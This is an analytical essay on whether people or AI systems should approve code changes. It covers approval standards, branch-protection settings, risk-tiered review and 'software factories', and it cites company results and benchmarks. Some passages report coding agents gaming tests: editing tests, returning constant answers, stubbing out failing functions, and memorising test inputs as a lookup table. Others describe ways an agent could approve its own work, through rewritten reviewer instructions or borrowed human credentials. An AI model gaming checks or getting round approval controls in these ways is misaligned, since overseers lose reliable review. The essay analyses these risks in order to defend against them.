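Separation of duties protects a company against both fraud and error. A programmer at the shop who wants to send a cent of every refund to a private account must either deceive a colleague or recruit one, and recruiting is risky because the colleague may report it. Review by a colleague also helps catch honest mistakes, because the colleague doesn't share all of the author's assumptions.

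Developers may be able to influence an AI reviewer's decision on their own changes. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. This is convenient while Copilot only comments, but once its approval counts, a developer can rewrite its instructions in the same pull request that needs approval. A company that lets Copilot approve pull requests should at least exclude those that change its instruction files.

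Supporters of human approval sometimes appeal to formal standards, but the standards differ on whether the second party must be human.

Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires a manual or automated review of custom software before release. If the review is manual, requirement 6.2.3.1 requires that individuals other than the author carry it out and that management approve the result. That clause doesn't apply to automated review, but a separate rule on changes to live systems still requires documented approval by "authorized parties". The standard doesn't specify that these parties must be people, although its drafters presumably assumed they would be.

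SLSA, an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) framework that deals with tampering in the software supply chain, is the clearest of the three. At level 4, the highest level of its source track, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. The author can be one of the two, so a change submitted under a developer's name needs only one other person's review, while the same change submitted under a coding agent's own account needs two. The lower levels don't require a second person.

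DO-178C is a standard for software in aircraft. For the most critical class, where a failure could cause a crash, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence. For verification, this means that someone other than the developer of an item must check it, though the definition also accepts a tool that does the equivalent of the human check. Using a tool is harder in practice, because when nobody verifies its output, its user must qualify it by producing evidence that it works dependably. That is feasible for a program with fixed rules but much harder for a language model, whose answers can vary from one run to the next.

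Of the three, only SLSA's top level clearly requires a person to approve every change. A company could satisfy the other two without a human reviewer for every change if it convinced an assessor that its tools were good enough.

### When the platform counts a bot

A company can adopt human approval as its policy and still fail to enforce it. Suppose it requires one approval for every pull request. An administrator later lets Copilot approve changes, mainly to speed up work on the help pages, and forgets to limit it to those files. A coding agent opens a pull request that alters the refund code, Copilot approves it, and auto-merge merges it. The platform correctly records that the change had its one required approval, even though no person approved it.

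Anthropic, which now sells an approving agent itself, warns in its course page on review that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval as one of them. The page recommends a set of settings that work only together.

| Setting | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Require approval from a code owner | Any account with permission to approve can satisfy the rule, including a bot |
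| Give every path an owner | Files without an owner need only the plain count |
| Make sure all owners are people | A bot can approve as the owner |
| Dismiss approvals when new commits arrive | Code can enter the change after a person approved it |
| Turn off bypass | Someone with special permission can merge without approval |
| Keep owners' credentials away from agents | An agent can approve under a person's name |

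"Every path" has to include the file that lists the owners. Otherwise a change to that file could remove the protection from all the others.

Dismissing old approvals defends against what GitHub's *About protected branches* calls "hijacked" pull requests, in which someone adds unapproved content to an approved change. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* gives the example of an attacker who inserts dangerous code just before the merge. Agents make late additions routine even without an attacker, since tools such as PR Steward and Agent Merge keep pushing fixes. If old approvals are dismissed, the owner must approve the change again after each fix. An approval can also lapse because a related change merged first, so the owners of a busy repository may have to approve the same work repeatedly. This is tedious, and people approving a change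 for the third time are unlikely to reread all of it.

The rule about credentials matters because the platform can check only which account approved a change. Many coding agents run on a developer's computer and may be able to use that developer's access. If the developer is a code owner, the agent could approve a change, and the record would show the developer as the approver.

Turning off bypass can also delay urgent repairs. If the refund code is paying people twice on a Sunday night, the engineer on duty can't merge a repair until a second person wakes up to approve it. Supporters would probably reply that critical systems should have two people on call.

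### Approval as a formality

Even with every setting in place, the platform can guarantee only that a person clicked a button. Critics raised this problem when Fedora adopted its rule. In *Fedora Council has approved the latest version of the AI-Assisted Contributions policy*, a thread on the forum of the operating system Qubes OS, one commenter joked that an AI could now review Fedora's code with a pet fish as the final arbiter. The commenter's point was that a project can appoint a human who always agrees with the AI, and that even a well-meaning reviewer could end up doing so after getting lost in the complexity. There is evidence that people do approve changes without reading them closely.

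Another critic in Fedora's discussion of the draft, *Council Policy Proposal*, asked why the project should exclude a system that had proved 99.999 per cent correct. Nobody has demonstrated an AI reviewer that good, and at Anthropic's peak of about 30,000 merges a day, even that system would approve a bad change roughly every three days. Human reviewers surely do worse, so if such a system existed, the case for a person would have to rest on accountability and on deciding whether a change should exist.

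Supporters can reply that a hurried approval still deters fraud, because a dishonest programmer can't predict which changes a colleague will read closely. This seems right, but deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. They can also argue that an approval assigns responsibility even if the approver only skimmed the change. That is a poor defence, because if an engineer has to approve 200 changes a day, blaming them for a faulty one doesn't make the software any safer.

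A better reply is that a team should merge only as much code as its people have the attention to review. Under LLVM's "golden rule", contributors should send only changes whose benefit to the project outweighs the time maintainers spend reviewing them. The coding tool Kilo Code asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once, and PocketBase, a database project, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders.

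Open-source maintainers can do this fairly easily because they have no obligations to strangers. A company would have to hold back its own engineers and give up much of the speed it bought coding agents for. An insulin pump maker might well accept that for the code that controls the dose, but it seems harder to justify for the help pages on the company's website.

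## The case for scaling human approval to risk

Requiring a person to approve every change means that a colleague must review a typo fix in a help page as well as a new way of paying refunds. Supporters of scaling approval to risk think this wastes attention. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code team published a full account of its alternative, in which Wang calls "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for the better question of what could go wrong with a change and which check is the right one to catch it.

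For example, if the shop's cancel button doesn't work on older phones, a test on an older phone will find the fault more reliably than a colleague reading the code. If nobody has decided what should happen to gift vouchers, someone has to choose, because no test can settle that. A rule that only requires a person to approve the change treats both cases the same.

The team counts both the hours people spend reviewing code and the hours they spend repairing what bad code breaks, because reducing review time is pointless if repair time grows by as much. It therefore tracks the number of human approvals and comments on each change and how long the change waits for a person, with revert and incident rates as a guardrail. Its goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. This is ambitious because an engineer who asks Claude for a change already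 counts as that person, which leaves no room for a separate human reviewer.

### The Claude Code team's layers

Most of the checking now happens before a pull request exists. An engineer gives Claude a way to check its work, such as tests, a build or a screenshot to compare with the design, and asks to see the output. A second agent then reads the diff without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. According to @IT, many engineers also run in-house routines that look for bugs, simplify the diff or test the feature end to end. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that Claude's results get two to three times better when it can verify its own work.

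Opening the pull request starts the required CI, which runs style and type checks, tests on every platform, a build and packaging. Any failure blocks the merge. Claude's code review then checks whether the change does what its author said it would, fits the system and leaves other features working. It drops findings about only style or tidiness. Unresolved findings from this review or the separate security review also block the merge.

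The next layer determines how many people must approve. A classifier reads the change and assigns it to one of three tiers.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the auto-updater and the system prompt (Claude Code's standing instructions to the model) | One |
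| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can trigger human review even when the tier doesn't require it, and changes to some file paths always need human approval, regardless of the classifiers' results. Only approvals from people count toward the numbers in the table. Otherwise, two more copies of Claude could approve a high-risk change that Claude wrote, and they might well share its blind spots.

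The middle tier is broader than one might expect. Ordinary product changes still need a person's approval. The auto-updater needs only one approval, even though a broken updater could stop users from receiving the fix.

Additions behind a flag belong in the lowest tier because code that nobody can reach does little harm. But the risk returns when someone turns the flag on, so a team that relies on flags in this way needs a check at that point too. For example, the shop's refund code could merge unread in March because it is switched off, then go live in May through a change to one setting.

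The Claude Code team handles part of this risk by releasing in stages. After approval, a change passes through the merge queue. New behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's employees first, then to users on the "latest" release channel, and finally to those on the "stable" channel. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can turn off its feature flag. After an incident, the team asks which layer should have caught the problem. It does not yet automatically tighten approval when reverts or incidents rise.

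The team took more than six months to reach this point. In July, two members explained the process on stage to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then removed human review for particular files when, as Cat Wu put it, "code review is catching 100% of the issues there". When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set, and later versions of the AI reviewer must catch it.

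This is a careful way to extend trust, but the 100 per cent figure covers only issues that somebody found. A bug that both Claude and the human reviewer missed would have lowered the score only once it caused trouble.

### The June to September figures

The team's main evidence is that from June to September 2026 its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. If less human review had let many more bad changes through, the revert share should have risen. But the tiers may not have contributed to the improvement.

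The mix of changes could explain the whole result. Suppose a team merges 600 ordinary changes and 400 trivial ones, and reverts 5 per cent of the ordinary changes and 0.5 per cent of the trivial ones. That makes 32 reverts in 1,000 changes, or 3.2 per cent. If coding agents then add 1,200 trivial changes and nothing else is different, the team reverts 38 of 2,200, or 1.7 per cent. Merges have more than doubled and the revert share has fallen by 46 per cent, yet no kind of change has become safer and the team has more reverts than before. It is unknown whether something like this happened at Anthropic, but teams do tend to make many small changes when code takes little effort to write. Revert rates for each tier would show whether the mix explains the result.

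There was also no control group, and the team changed several other things. By July its engineers were working with a new model, Fable, which Wu called a "step change improvement", and better models may simply have written better code. By then Claude Tag, an agent that works from the team's Slack channels, was producing 65 per cent of the product engineering team's merged pull requests. InfoQ notes that the team also revised its AI reviewer, partly because one pull request had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

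Wu's six months of gradual removal had passed by early July, so the June figure already includes changes that no person reviewed. The period therefore also can't show how results differed before and after the tiers were introduced, because human review had already been reduced when it began and may have fallen further during it.

Reverts are an imperfect measure of harm. They miss defects that nobody has noticed, especially in the latest changes, where users have had the least time to find them. They can also miss faults that engineers handle by turning off a flag or merging a correction, because neither has to count as a revert. A team that gets better at using flags will therefore revert less, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

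### How other companies decide what is risky

Companies outside Anthropic have adopted similar schemes, but they disagree about how to recognise a risky change. Size is the easiest thing to measure. Cloudflare uses it to decide how many agents review a change. At Intercom, which makes customer service software, the reviewing agent does not approve large pull requests. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* argues that this encourages engineers to make small changes, which are easier to test and undo.

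North (2026) argues in *Review is the bottleneck now* that the size of a change is almost useless for judging its risk. A twelve-line migration that adds an index to a table of fifty million rows can lock the table and take the product down, while a 3,000-line change that regenerates a client library from an updated schema is nearly harmless. North is right about how much damage a change can do, but Intercom is also right that a large change is harder to check. Even the system at North's own company, the data-backup provider Rewind, won't review a change of more than about 10,000 lines.

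Meta, the owner of Facebook, also considers where a change came from. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews low-risk changes and merges those that pass. Many of these changes come from automated routines that each make one kind of edit, such as deleting unused code. A routine qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them. Meta limits how many changes each routine can merge in a day, and blocks some routines permanently. A statistical model also scores every change for risk. To be merged by RADAR, a change must score in the safest half if it comes from a routine on an approved list, in the safest fifth if it comes from another bot, and, by default, in the safest twentieth if a person wrote it.

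It can make sense to review engineers' changes more strictly than a bot's. A bot that has deleted unused code 5,000 times will probably do much the same thing next time, while an engineer's next change could be anything.

Other companies use simpler rules. The software company Camunda normally requires a second person, but its *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* makes an exception for low-risk changes that an AI has reviewed. These include documentation, typo fixes, internal tools and "configuration changes". The last is surprising, because a setting can turn on a feature or break a login. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* recommends classifying whole repositories, so that a throwaway internal tool gets light or automated review and a core service always gets a human reviewer. This approach is crude, but it removes the need to guess how risky each diff is.

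Danjou would merge routine updates to outside libraries automatically if they pass their checks, and save close reading for changes that alter behaviour, touch shared interfaces or are hard to undo. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, leaves much of the sorting to the developers who make the changes. He says they should test their work, ask colleagues about the decisions they are unsure of, and merge the rest without review if the team trusts them and has good automated checks. This makes good use of what developers know, but works less well for what they have overlooked. For example, a developer who forgot about gift vouchers won't ask a colleague about them.

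Whoever controls these rules decides who must approve a change. At Rewind, AI agents report findings, and ordinary tested code turns them into a decision. That code can't override a policy file that sends a person any change to authentication, secrets, encryption or the approval rules themselves. The company's bot may approve a pull request that another agent wrote, but a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for it. Stark describes a related safeguard at the software company Ona, where the head of product design and engineering must approve changes to the criteria or the agent's review prompt. Replacing the AI model counts as a material change to the policy. This is sensible because a new model could move thousands of changes into a lower tier without anyone editing a rule.

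### Results outside Anthropic

Vercel, a web hosting company, has published the most useful comparison, because it separates low-risk changes that people reviewed from those they didn't. In the repository that holds its marketing site, sign-up flow and dashboards, an AI classifier labels each change high or low risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without human review and two of the 513 (0.39 per cent) that people reviewed.

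Vercel did not assign changes at random to the reviewed group, which it calls a control group. Engineers could still ask for a review of any change, and they presumably asked more often when something worried them. If so, the unreviewed changes were safer to begin with. The sample is also small enough that, by Vercel's calculation, the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6 per cent, about one and a half times the rate in the reviewed group. The trial makes a large increase in reverts unlikely for this kind of change, but it can't rule out a modest one.

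Meta's RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate.

Most of that gap could come from selection. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 per cent of changes account for the remaining 40 per cent. A flagged change is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if both receive the same review. RADAR adds several more filters, so a fiftyfold difference is weak evidence that its review is better than a person's. It is much better evidence that Meta can tell which changes are safe, which triage requires.

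Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent, and the paper reports that safety remained stable. Comparing the two settings could have provided a cleaner test, but readers can't do so because the paper gives revert and incident rates only for the whole set of changes.

Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53 per cent of AI-written backend changes and 5.39 per cent of those written by people. Intercom presents this as support for its automated approvals, but the comparison groups changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them. Agents drive more than 93 per cent of the company's pull requests and its AI approves only about 19 per cent, so a person must have approved most of the AI-written changes. In a smaller but more relevant pilot, the company's AI approved over 100 changes and nobody reverted any of them.

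Other small trials have had similarly clean results. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at the messaging company Customer.io. North reports no incidents or reverts in about two weeks of data. With no incidents in 500 changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or one in 170. That rate would be tolerable for edits to a help page, but a payments team would want a much lower limit.

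### When the classifier is wrong

If a person approves every change, a dangerous one that the AI reviewer misses still has to get past a colleague. Under triage, a dangerous change wrongly labelled low-risk goes through without human review, and nothing in the record marks it as unusual.

Vercel's classifier labels 92 per cent of security changes and 93 per cent of data-integrity changes as high risk, and the other 7 to 8 per cent as low. Two fixed rules catch some of these errors, since a person must review any change that affects 100 or more files or a path with a code owner. But the classifier receives only the diff, the title and the description, and it defaults to low if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. The one-line change that, according to Anthropic, would have broken authentication looked routine. If the danger lay in another file, a classifier like Vercel's would have found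 no evidence of it.

Defenders of triage reply that a colleague's review might not have helped. Intercom points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused one of its past outages. This alone proves little, because if people approved every change, they necessarily approved every bad one. Vercel has a better example from its trial, in which one rollback involved an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labelled the change high risk, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it anyway.

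Meta looked at the question more systematically by having experts examine the production incidents. According to a footnote in the paper, none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a person wouldn't have caught them either. If so, this is the most direct evidence for the defenders, although the experts worked for the company that built the system and already knew how each case had turned out.

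The stronger reply is that triage gives people more time for the changes that matter. Suppose that reviewers who have to look at everything catch 30 of every 100 dangerous changes. If a classifier passes 92 of those 100 to people, reviewers need to catch 30 of the 92, or 33 per cent, to do equally well overall. That is a small improvement for someone with less than half the workload. If the classifier passes on only 60, as Meta's score would if Meta sent just the riskiest tenth of changes to people, reviewers would have to catch half of the dangerous changes they see. Meta's actual thresholds are much more cautious.

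It is less clear whether reviewers improve. At Vercel, their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and large high-risk changes got a first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 per cent. Yet people rubber-stamped high-risk changes almost as often as before, 11.9 per cent of the time, down from 12.4. Vercel also attributes the higher security figure to "stage 2" of the trial. If that means the second phase, when the agent labelled changes but people still had to approve them all, the increase came from the labels and not from reviewers having more time. A company could then get the same benefit by labelling risky changes and keeping human approval for everything.

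The calculation also counts every dangerous change equally. If one of the eight missed by the classifier deletes customers' records, catching a few more broken pages elsewhere doesn't make up for it.

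## The case for code that no person reads

Triage still sends the riskiest changes to a person, but supporters of the third position would drop that review too. They argue that a team can judge software as its users do, by running it and seeing whether it does the right thing, and that reading the code adds too little to justify the wait.

The best-known account comes from StrongDM, a company that sells access-control software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a "software factory" whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing the code. StrongDM says that people still define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints that matter, and agents do the rest.

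McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. With earlier models, agents on long runs had accumulated errors until the program collapsed, but from late 2024 McCarthy saw long runs improve programs. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes Willison's visit to the team in October 2025. The team's software managed people's permissions across several connected services, and Willison was surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed AI code.

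### How a factory tests behaviour

The team began with ordinary tests, and the agents took shortcuts. If the only test of the shop's refund rule checks that a paid order qualifies for a refund, a function that always returns "yes" will pass, even though it will also approve refunds for orders that the shop has already refunded. An agent that can edit the test can pass even more easily by changing it.

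StrongDM therefore switched to scenarios, which are stories about a user trying to complete a task from start to finish. In one scenario for the shop, a customer pays half with a gift voucher, cancels before the parcel leaves, and expects both the voucher and the card payment back. The team often stores scenarios outside the code base, where the coding agent can't see them. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers who try hard to break the product.

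Scenarios often involve other companies' services, and thousands of test runs an hour would exceed those services' usage limits. StrongDM had its agents build working imitations of Okta (which handles company logins), Slack, Jira and three Google products. As Willison understood it, an agent received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that responded to requests the same way. The team then checked the imitation against the software libraries that customers use to connect to the real service. Imitations also make dangerous failures safe to test. The shop could have a fake card processor issue a refund and then drop the connection, to see whether the shop's code sends the refund again.

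Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team runs the scenarios repeatedly and measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user, often using a language model as the judge. This measure suits a chatbot better than a permissions system. A permissions system could score 99 per cent and still be unsafe, because in the other 1 per cent of runs it gave a stranger access to the payroll.

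### Why the tests have to be hidden

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can mislead by giving coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that covered each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real users would. For example, a database might pass one visible test for joining two tables and another for grouping rows, but a hidden test would run a query that needs both. The specification already required everything in the hidden tests.

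Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests were often much worse. On programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. On programs above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them, and giving agents more attempts didn't reliably help.

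As *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any cheating. The agent may have built something that doesn't work. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the whole gap as a measure of cheating. A team that never reads the code has the same problem whether or not the agent cheated, since its visible tests make the program look better than it is.

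Hidden scenarios can also lose their value with use. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the factory keeps working until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing. Each failed round therefore gives the agents some information about the scenarios, and after enough rounds the agents may fit the program to those specific scenarios. Machine-learning researchers guard against this by keeping a final set of examples that they use only once. A factory could do the same, but McCarthy doesn't describe such a set.

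### The Bun port

Testing behaviour works best when an existing program defines what is correct. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May, for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

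The agents had two guides to correct behaviour: the old file that each new file had to match, and Bun's existing test suite. The suite was written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. People had decided what these tests required before the port began, and the team did not skip or delete any of them. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They were given only the diff and were told to assume that it was wrong.

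The agents still took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed this and changed the instructions.

Sumner read "a lot of the code" in Bun's Rust translation beside the Zig original, so Bun is not an example of code that no person read. Sumner also read the translation guide, monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands by hand. But the change added more than a million lines, and nobody can read that many closely in 11 days, so much of the code presumably merged without any person reading it.

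By 8 July, the team knew of 19 things that the port had broken, and had fixed them all. In one case, a line that checked for errors also updated a list of files. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version that users receive, so automatic page reloading sometimes failed for users but worked in the developers' version. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed.

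Nineteen faults is a low number for a program of this size, but the count covers less than two months, and all of them got past more than a million checks. Few projects have tests as extensive as Bun's, and a new feature such as the shop's cancel button can't be checked against an older version.

An existing program can also keep changing while agents copy it. In a post that Willison quoted in November 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, discussed AI-made copies of curl in Rust. During the roughly three weeks that agents spent on the copies, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs that none of the copies had fixed. Bun avoided this problem because the team that owned the original was replacing it.

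### The argument that reading was already weak

Supporters can argue that human review was never careful enough for its loss to matter, even if tests don't catch everything. Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, asks whether anyone can sensibly evaluate a 40,000-line change. He doubts that splitting it into 4,000 small ones would help, since a reviewer could read every piece and still not know whether the whole was a good idea. Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, and wants the automated steps before release to provide the assurance instead. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) provides some evidence for the supporters' premise. It found that reviewers on one team never raised 71 per cent of the problems that an AI audit detected.

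But a weak check can still be worth having if it catches what other checks miss. Bristowe partly agrees and would keep human review to catch design problems and teach junior engineers. The factory's second rule would remove those benefits too.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

Security is the biggest problem for the factory model. Tests check that a program does what it should, so they can miss harmful behavior that an attacker may find and that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a feature that unpacks uploaded files can handle every normal file correctly and still let a specially made one overwrite other parts of the system.

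Vinext is Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* says that one engineer and an AI model built it in a week for about $1,100. InfoQ reports that code merged when it passed the tests, which included more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests. Cloudflare had taken tests from Next.js's suite. Some customers were already using vinext in production when Cloudflare announced it.

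Within days, the security team at Vercel, which develops Next.js, had reported seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical, according to PentesterLab (2026). The security firm Hacktron scanned the code with its own AI tool and confirmed 24 findings by hand. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) explains that one flaw could show a user another person's private data when their requests arrived at the same time. The tests had sent only one request at a time. Another flaw arose because Next.js has an undocumented rule about when it may reuse a stored response. Its developers had added the rule after problems in production, but no test covered it, so the agent could not learn it from the tests.

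Both vinext and Bun had an existing program and a large test suite to work from. Bun's agents translated the old code, so they could copy a precaution even if no one had written down why it was there. The vinext agent instead rebuilt the behaviour from its description and tests, and lost whatever those left out.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more systematically in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code from each program, and asked six AI agents to write it again. Each task had three versions, which required the agents to write one or more functions, whole files, or a large part of the program. The specifications described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

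| Result across 450 tasks | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code works | 73.6% | 91.3% |
| Code works and resists the attack | 16.4% | 25.1% |

So for every agent, at least two-thirds of the working code was vulnerable. An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), found exploitable flaws in more than 70 per cent of working code. These rates would overstate the risk in ordinary software, because Wu and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and favoured difficult cases. The agents also had one attempt each and no separate security review. Still, the results show that a team can't assume code is secure because its features work, even with Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the test.

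This evidence counts against relying on functional tests alone, but it doesn't prove that a person should read the code. Hacktron found the flaws in vinext with an AI scanner, and used a person mainly to decide which findings were real and how much they mattered. A factory could add an agent that reviews the code for ways to attack it without breaking either of the factory's rules.

### What supporters answer, and what they have measured

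StrongDM's principles already include "adversarial use" among the material a factory can learn from. Bristowe would write security requirements as rules that software checks before every deployment. Bun's team went further after its merge, with 11 rounds of AI security review and a program that continuously feeds random input to Bun's parsers. These measures cover much more than a list of expected features, but they still depend on a person or model thinking of the right kind of attack.

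In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*, Chauhan (2026), one of StrongDM's three founding team members, is more cautious than the two rules suggest. Chauhan would keep the tests out of the coding agent's reach and require evidence from before and after each change. For a bug, that means showing that the failure happened before the fix and stopped afterwards. Chauhan would also let the agent conclude that no change is needed, because otherwise it may invent a bug and fix that. Obvious work can go straight through, but "scary stuff" should wait for a person.

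This is close to scaling approval to risk, although the person might look at the plan and the evidence without reading any code. It also requires the factory to recognise what is scary, and triage has the same problem. Chauhan admits that a factory can check the wrong thing, that agents can learn to satisfy the tests instead of the user, and that the imitation services can drift from the real ones. Others in the business want a person to remain responsible for each change. In *Why software factories fail without humans* (Horthy, Desai and Lines, 2026), three executives at development-tool companies discuss why human ownership of pull requests remains non-negotiable.

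Supporters have published much more about how much code they produce than about how well it works. McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security incidents. StrongDM released some of the factory's code. A reader in the Hacker News thread copied as *Building Attractor* took a few minutes to find several likely bugs that the factory had left in, including places where the program silently ignored errors. One quick reading proves little about the whole program, but a team member promised to set agents to work on the problems and conceded that human experts could still generally beat the models.

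*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a larger experiment at OpenAI, in which a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. The product had about a million lines, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and hundreds of people inside the company had used it. The team made human review optional, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is plausible for an internal test product whose mistakes the team can correct quickly, but much less so for the shop's refunds.

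Lopopolo gives no defect rate either, but reports one drawback. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, because Codex copied bad patterns it found in the repository. They later wrote their standards down as rules and had agents do the cleanup, in changes that a person could usually review in under a minute. After five months, the team didn't know whether a program built this way would stay coherent over several years.

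## How well AI reviewers find defects

A team that drops human review for some or all of its changes relies on AI reviewers to find defects. The makers of these tools mostly publish figures on how rarely the tools' findings are wrong, but the number of defects the tools miss matters more for approval.

### Precision and recall

Suppose the online shop's developers make 1,000 changes, and 200 of them contain one defect each. An AI reviewer with 60 per cent recall catches 120 of these defects. If it also posts five mistaken findings, its precision is 120 out of 125, or 96 per cent. Developers will probably like it because nearly everything it reports is worth fixing, but it misses the other 80 defects.

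If the tool only comments, a colleague may catch some of the 80 defective changes it missed. If the team lets it approve every change on which it finds nothing, it approves 875 changes, including those 80. Precision does not affect how many defective changes it approves. With 120 mistaken findings instead of five, precision falls to 50 per cent and developers start to complain, but the tool still approves the same 80. Raising recall to 90 per cent would cut them to 20.

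Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. A developer who reads a finding can often tell whether it is real, so a company can count the mistaken ones. Measuring recall requires knowing which defects the tool missed, and some of those won't surface for months.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic published results from its own pull requests when it launched Code Review in March 2026.

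| Size of pull request | Share with findings | Average number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 changed lines | 84% | 7.5 |
| Fewer than 50 changed lines | 31% | 0.5 |

Engineers marked less than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. This suggests high precision, although a correct finding can still be trivial. The true share of incorrect findings is probably somewhat higher, because engineers can ignore a finding they think is wrong without marking it.

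None of these figures measures recall, the share of actual defects that the tool finds. If a typical large pull request contains eight defects, 7.5 findings is nearly all of them, but if it contains thirty, the tool misses three-quarters. The published figures would be the same in either case. The 84 per cent figure shows only how often the tool reports anything, so a tool that flagged one variable name in every pull request would score 100 per cent.

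The figures for small changes matter more for approval. Code Review found nothing in 69 per cent of them, and a team would be most willing to merge these changes without a person approving them. The figures don't show how many of these changes were free of defects.

The test set that the Claude Code team builds from past incidents is more useful here. According to @IT, it also includes pull requests that needed reverting, and engineers who know the code confirmed each bug and its location. The team scores its AI reviewer on the set every day and after every change to the prompt, tools or model. This measures recall, but only for bugs that got past the checks once, which are probably harder to find than most. The set also can't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

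### What developers do with AI comments

Outside researchers can rarely see a company's incidents, so they have studied public projects, where anyone can check what developers did after an AI reviewer commented. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025 across 300 open-source projects. In about 114,000 of them, the reviewer proposed replacement code. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the line to something closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the new line remained in the merged code.

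Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the suggestions from AI agents and 56.5 per cent of those from people. The gap was nearly as wide for suggestions about defects, at 16.7 against 53.7 per cent, which suggests that the agents' lower rate was not due to proposing too many cosmetic changes.

The five out of six AI findings that developers didn't adopt weren't all wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7 per cent were incorrect or would have broken the code. For another 35.2 per cent, the developer fixed the problem differently or claimed to have fixed it, which suggests that the agent had found a real problem.

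If the same proportions held for all unadopted suggestions, about 24 per cent of all the agents' suggestions would have been wrong, far more than Anthropic's figure of less than 1 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a bad suggestion can accompany a correct finding, and because the sample covers many products, most of them running on 2025 models. People may also be more likely to reply when they disagree. Even so, one maker's figure may not describe AI reviewers in general.

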